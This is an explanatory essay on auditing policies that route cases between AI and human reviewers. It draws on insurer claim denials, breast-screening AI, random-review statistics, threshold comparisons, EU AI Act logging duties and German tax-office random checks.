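Cigna replied that the system wasn't AI, that it sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures, and that patients had already received the care. Patients sued in a federal court in California, arguing that their plans promised a decision by a medical director. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would break the law.

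State laws passed since SB 1120 differ in how they would treat such a signature. Nebraska forbids insurers to use an AI algorithm as the "sole basis" for a refusal, so an insurer could claim that a doctor's click satisfies the law. Texas prohibits automated systems from making an adverse decision even partly, which is much harder to satisfy with a click. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent judgment. California's law lists what the doctor must consider, including the patient's history, which nobody can weigh in 1.2 seconds. These laws generally don't cover employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, because federal law governs those plans.

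A patient who wants to know whether a review was real should ask what the reviewer opened, how long it stayed open and whether the reviewer could approve the claim without anyone else's permission. How often reviewers overrule the software is less informative, because a low rate can mean either careless doctors or accurate software. Even a real review doesn't guarantee a correct result, as Michigan's unemployment fraud cases showed.

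Insurers could afford to review claims properly instead of refusing them with a click. If a proper review took five minutes, 300,000 refusals would take 25,000 hours. At $200 an hour, that is about $17 per claim, while the treatments on Cigna's list typically cost a few hundred dollars.

A right to appeal is a poor substitute for review before a refusal. Cigna estimated in internal documents that about 5% of patients would appeal, according to ProPublica. At that rate, 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would stand without anyone having read the file. A duty to review each claim before refusing it would also protect patients who don't appeal. Like the prohibition that the Court found in Article 22, it would apply without their having to ask.

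## How can a routing policy be audited?

A woman whose scan the AI wrongly clears has no reason to complain because, unlike a patient whose insurer refuses a claim, she doesn't know that anything went wrong. The hospital has to look for such mistakes itself, and its ordinary records won't reveal them.

### Why ordinary records mislead

When a routing policy leaves a case to the algorithm, nobody learns what a person would have decided, and often nobody learns the correct answer either. Because the policy determines which cases get a reliable answer, or label, the labelled cases are not a fair sample of all cases. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

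In the running example, doctors find 85 cancers when the AI keeps 7,000 scans, all of them on deferred scans. At first, the hospital knows of no other cancers, so a manager who checked the policy against the hospital's own diagnoses would conclude that it had never wrongly kept a scan. When the AI keeps 8,000 scans, doctors find 79 cancers. That drop of six is easy to overlook because the number found would typically vary by about nine from year to year by chance.

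Some outcomes become known only later. If the hospital links its screening records to a cancer registry, it can find women who developed symptoms after an all-clear, including those who went elsewhere for treatment, but this can take two years or more. In other fields, the outcome may never be known. A bank that refuses an honest applicant doesn't find out that she would have used the account honestly.

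Retraining can make the problem worse. If the AI keeps a scan with an unusual tumour, the scan may enter the next training set as an example of a healthy breast. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to limit such feedback loops.

### Random review of kept cases

The most direct remedy is to have people review a random sample of kept cases. If the false omission rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ reviewed cases include no misses is

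$$(1-p)^n.$$

An auditor who finds no misses can ask how high $p$ could be before such a clean sample became a 5% fluke. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the false omission rate. To show that the rate is below 0.15%, the level in the example when the AI keeps 8,000 scans, the hospital needs 2,000 clean reviews. At 50 scans an hour, that takes 40 hours.

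A good policy will often fail this test. When the AI keeps 7,000 scans, the true miss rate is five in 7,000. That is less than half the limit, but a sample of 2,000 would still include 1.4 misses on average. The chance of finding no misses is roughly 24% if the sample comes from a long period of screening at that rate, and 19% if it comes from a single batch of 7,000. Finding a miss doesn't prove the policy is unsafe, but the hospital would then need a larger sample to show that the rate is below the limit.

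| Misses found | Reviews needed to show a rate below 0.15% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 |
| 1 | About 3,200 |
| 2 | About 4,200 |
| 3 | About 5,200 |

The hospital should choose the sample size in advance, because an auditor who keeps adding reviews until the result looks good will sometimes approve a bad policy. To have an 80% chance of passing at the true rate, the hospital would need to plan about 11,000 reviews, more than all the scans the AI keeps in the example. A small service would need several years to do this, or would have to pool its results with other hospitals that use the same software and threshold on similar patients.

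The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every miss. If they catch only a share $s$, the bound rises to $3/(sn)$. With reviewers who find 82% of cancers, as the doctors in the example do when they read everything, 2,000 clean reviews show only that the rate is below 0.18%. The chance of a clean result also rises from 24% to 31%, so reviewers' errors make a policy look safer than it is.

Reviewers who know that the AI has cleared every scan in front of them may well become careless. The hospital can avoid this by mixing the sampled scans, unmarked, into the ordinary queue. It also learns what its doctors would have decided under normal conditions. But if doctors wrongly recall 5% of healthy women, 2,000 extra readings would lead to about 100 needless recalls, so a second doctor should probably confirm each recall first.

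A hospital can find more misses with the same number of reviews by reviewing more of the scans near the threshold. If the AI keeps 8,000 scans, reviewers could read 500 of the 1,000 highest-scoring ones and 500 of the other 7,000. They would find about four misses on average, compared with 1.5 in a simple random sample of 1,000. To estimate the total, the auditor counts each miss in the high-scoring group twice and each miss in the other group 14 times, because reviewers read half of the first group and one in 14 of the second. Every kept scan must have some chance of review, because the estimate would otherwise leave out any misses among the excluded scans.

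### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

An auditor can also use the threshold as a kind of experiment. Two scans with almost the same score may be almost equally suspicious, yet the policy leaves one to the algorithm and sends the other to a doctor. Economists call this use of a threshold a regression discontinuity design, and *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) applies it to routing.

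Let $K$ be a case's score, with higher scores favouring deferral, and let $\kappa$ be the threshold. Let $T(1)$ be 1 if a person would judge the case correctly and 0 if not, and let $T(0)$ be the same for the AI. The quantity to estimate is

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[\,T(1) - T(0) \mid K = \kappa\,],$$

the average gain in accuracy from having a person decide a case that lies exactly at the threshold. Nobody has to see both answers on the same case. The auditor estimates how accurate people are on deferred cases as the score falls towards $\kappa$, and how accurate the AI is on kept cases as the score rises towards it. The difference between the two estimates is $\tau$.

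This works only if neither the person's accuracy nor the AI's would jump at the threshold for some other reason. No test can confirm that assumption, but Palomba and colleagues describe checks that can provide evidence against it. If unusually many cases fall just to one side of the threshold, someone may be manipulating scores. Cases on the two sides should also have similar characteristics that deferral can't affect, such as patient age, and the same calculation at a made-up threshold should normally show no jump. The assumption could also fail if experts try harder on cases they know the AI has deferred.

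The method also assumes that the policy's routing of one case doesn't affect the result in another. That is doubtful in a busy hospital, where each extra scan may tire the radiologist who reads the next one.

In a test on synthetic data, having a person decide cases at the threshold lowered accuracy by about 36 percentage points when the AI kept 20% of cases and raised it by about 49 points when the AI kept 60%. The effect was close to zero when the AI kept between 40% and 50%, the range in which the person and the AI together were most accurate. A positive effect therefore suggests deferring more cases to the person, and a negative one suggests letting the AI keep more.

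A hospital would have to adapt that rule, because accuracy treats a false alarm and a missed cancer as equally bad and ignores the cost of a doctor's time. The method also works with other measures, such as expected loss. With that measure, the deferral rule implies that the benefit of having a doctor read a scan at the threshold should equal the cost. If the benefit there is zero, the hospital is deferring too many scans.

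The estimate applies only at the threshold. If the model never learned to recognise a rare type of tumour and gives it a very low score, the scan will be far from the threshold. Comparing borderline scans will not reveal the problem, however many there are, but random review can. If the hospital has used two thresholds on similar patients, as in the example, the auditor can also estimate the effect for scans that score between them, under further assumptions.

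The comparison makes up for not knowing what a doctor would have said about a kept scan, but the hospital still has to wait to learn which women on both sides of the threshold had cancer. Even then, there may be too few cancers to compare. The 1,000 scans just above the 7,000 threshold contain only seven cancers, and those just below it contain at most five. On the four real datasets that Palomba and colleagues used, most of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, partly because the test sets were small.

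Deferred cases are easier to audit if the system stores the answer the AI would have given. The auditor can then compare the person and the AI on every deferred case, not only on those at the threshold. This comparison is more informative than the overall accuracy that researchers usually report. If the policy defers 30% of cases and people are ten points more accurate on them than the AI, overall accuracy rises by only three points. In tests, deferring a fifth of chest X-rays to people improved accuracy on those X-rays by about 21 points, whereas deferring galaxy images brought no significant improvement, whatever share was deferred.

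### Subgroups, workloads and tired experts

A policy can work well on average but badly for some patients. When Palomba and colleagues split the chest X-rays by sex, deferral improved accuracy by up to 26 points for men, while the gains for women were smaller and not statistically significant. They conclude that the system benefits men but not women. This finding is worth investigating, but the evidence for it is weak. The test set had roughly 880 X-rays, and only about 175 were deferred at the setting where men gained most. Also, a significant gain for one sex and a non-significant gain for the other don't establish that the gains differ.

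Random review has the same difficulty with small groups. If 200 of the 2,000 reviewed scans come from women in a minority group and all are clean, the upper bound for that group is 3/200, or 1.5%, which is higher than the 1% rate expected from clearing scans at random. To give these women the same assurance as everyone else, the hospital has to review 2,000 of their scans too.

For deferred cases, the auditor needs to know how many scans each radiologist received, of what kind and when. Individual error rates are much less reliable. If ten radiologists share the 3,000 deferred scans, each gets nine or ten cancers and misses one on average. Even if all ten are equally skilled, the chance that at least one misses three or more is above 50%. A policy that sends the hardest scans to the best radiologist could also make her look like the worst. To compare radiologists fairly, the hospital could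 assign a small share of deferred scans at random.

People's accuracy also changes over time. Radiologists' specificity, for example, fell between early and late morning, but accuracy can drift in much simpler work too. In a dataset of everyday images labelled by online workers, Mou and colleagues found nine people who had passed the attention checks but became more than ten points less accurate in the second half of their session.

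Their routing policy learns how accuracy usually changes during a session and can adjust for a person's recent results. Most of their tests used simulated experts, but they also replayed the real answers of three of the online workers. For those three, the policy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points more accurate than one that ignored time, though with 200 answers per person, the smallest gain could be chance. In the simulations, withholding recent results lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, so nearly all the improvement came from learning the usual pattern. Recent results mattered more when a person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

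A routing policy has a selective labels problem because it gets data on a person's accuracy only from the cases it sends her. If it rarely defers to a tired radiologist, it can't detect when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check. In cancer screening, feedback takes much longer than in their tests, because a radiologist may not learn for two years that she missed a tumour. A hospital would have to rely on test scans with known answers, or on how often a second reader disagrees with her.

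Mou and colleagues warn that records of an expert's correctness could be used to monitor individual workers, and say they should be used only for the deferral decision. Taken literally, that would also rule out using them in an audit. A reasonable compromise is to give auditors figures without names, grouped by hour and workload, and to keep managers who handle pay or promotion from seeing the individual records. If the system is high-risk, Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires an employer to tell workers and their representatives before using it.

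### What the law requires people to record

Auditors in the EU should have more records to examine once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer during use.

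The amended text that Osborne Clarke published sets minimum log contents, including who verified each result, only for remote biometric identification. For routing, the provider has to work out what to log. A provider might record every score but not the threshold, which would make the log almost useless for explaining why a doctor never saw a scan. Since moving the threshold may count as a substantial modification, the better reading is that Article 12 covers such changes.

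Article 26(6) requires the deployer to keep the logs it controls for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is too short for breast screening, because many missed cancers appear only in the second year. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could not match those cancers to the decisions in which they were missed.

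Article 26(5) requires the hospital, as deployer, to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system. It must also report serious incidents immediately. These duties help only if the hospital finds the missed cancers, but the Act doesn't expressly require it to review kept scans. The provider can fill this gap by including a schedule of random reviews in its instructions, which the hospital would then have to follow.

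Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The data may come from deployers, but the Article doesn't specify what they must send. A software company can see how many scans its product keeps at each hospital, but not which women later developed cancer, so the contract should require the hospital to share its review results and registry matches. The July 2026 amendments dropped a planned binding template for the monitoring plan. Guidance that includes a template is due instead by 2 September 2027.

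Makers of medical devices already have similar duties. The EU Medical Device Regulation requires them to monitor their products after sale, and makers of devices in classes IIb and III must update a safety report at least once a year. The AI Act lets them build its monitoring requirements into that system. The only incidents they must report under the Act are breaches of fundamental rights, so device law covers incidents such as a missed cancer.

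Incident reports are a weak way to monitor software that clears scans without a human reader. An overheating scanner is obviously faulty, but a wrong all-clear looks like a correct one until the patient becomes ill. Even then, only a count of errors over many cases can show whether the software has become worse.

### A German law that requires random checks

German tax law goes further than the AI Act by making random checks a condition of automated routing. Tax offices use risk management systems to decide which returns an official should examine, and computers can process the rest without an official. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code sets four minimum requirements for these systems, each of which has an equivalent in screening.

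| Requirement for tax offices | Equivalent in breast screening |
|---|---|
| Random selection of enough returns for officials to review comprehensively | Doctors carefully read a random sample of kept scans |
| Officials review the returns that the system singles out | Doctors read every deferred scan |
| Officials can select returns for comprehensive review themselves | A radiologist can pull out any kept scan |
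| Regular reviews of whether the system meets its objectives | The hospital compares missed cancers with the expected number |

Together, these rules cover kept cases, deferred cases, human judgement and the policy as a whole. But the law doesn't define how many random checks are enough, and it directs tax authorities to consider cost.

It also forbids publishing details of the system if that could endanger uniform and lawful taxation. Some secrecy is justified, because if taxpayers knew that officials examined only expense claims above €1,000, many would claim €999. This would also spoil a comparison of returns on either side of the threshold, because many claims just below it would be deliberately understated. But a tax office could publish how many random checks it made and how many errors they uncovered without revealing how to avoid selection. In screening, the case for secrecy is weaker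 because patients can't control whether their tumours fall below a threshold.

*Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by Rhineland-Palatinate's audit office, the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, found that the state's tax offices processed the randomly selected returns no more thoroughly than any others, and concluded that this didn't meet the legal requirement. In terms of the earlier formula, the offices had a sample of size $n$ but a low $s$. If officials notice only half of the errors in front of them, the true error rate could be twice as high as a clean sample suggests.

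The same office examined the risk classes that help determine how closely officials check a taxpayer's return. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021) explains that officials must reconsider a taxpayer's class when the system warns of a possible loss of tax, and change it when they receive information that affects the taxpayer's trustworthiness. This could become circular, as with the Dutch benefits model, because officials check taxpayers in a worse class more closely and so find more errors.

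Bavaria has had similar trouble. The state's audit office, ORH, found defects in the system more than ten years after its introduction and recommended giving higher priority to the IT projects meant to check it. ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2023) adds that the state should reconsider the risk classes because they have serious flaws. The Bavarian parliament took up the findings in May 2022. In a later follow-up under the same title, ORH reports that the finance ministry replied in November 2024 that it had covered the handling of random cases in training and at a conference of the responsible managers. A proposed comparison of two risk classes had gone forward for a feasibility check.

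These findings cover two of Germany's 16 states, so they don't prove that the law fails everywhere, but they do suggest that a duty to sample is not enough. An official with a full workload has little reason to spend an afternoon on a return that the computer rated low-risk, and a radiologist who reviews kept scans may go weeks without finding anything. Both need protected time and a definition of a thorough review. Someone else should check some of their work, for example by adding cases with known errors. The German law did at least give the auditors a standard to hold the tax offices to.

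### A minimum audit record

An auditor can't reconstruct a routing decision from the score alone, so whatever the law requires, a hospital would need to keep at least the following:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Its value, the dates it applied, who set it and the errors they expected |
| Reason for each routing | The score, the software version and any other factor that affected the choice, such as queue length or a manual override |
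| Workload | Who received each deferred scan and when, how many were waiting and when the reading took place |
| Sample results | How the hospital chose the kept scans, who reviewed them, what they found and what later diagnoses showed |
| Changes | What changed in the model, policy or staffing, who approved it and what tests came first |

The reason recorded for each routing decision has to match the type of policy. For a fixed threshold, the score and the threshold are enough. If the policy compares the AI with several doctors, the record should also include its estimate for each of them, or nobody will be able to tell why one doctor received the scan. For deferred scans, the record should include the answer the AI would have given, even if the radiologist didn't see it.

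Recording changes in advance can prevent harm as well as help explain it. Before the manager raises coverage from 7,000 to 8,000 scans, she would have to write down how many more cancers she expects the service to miss, and on what evidence. If her only evidence is the company's assurance, the hospital can test it by having doctors keep reading the extra 1,000 scans for one round of screening. The doctors would then find most of the cancers in those scans before any of the women received an all-clear.
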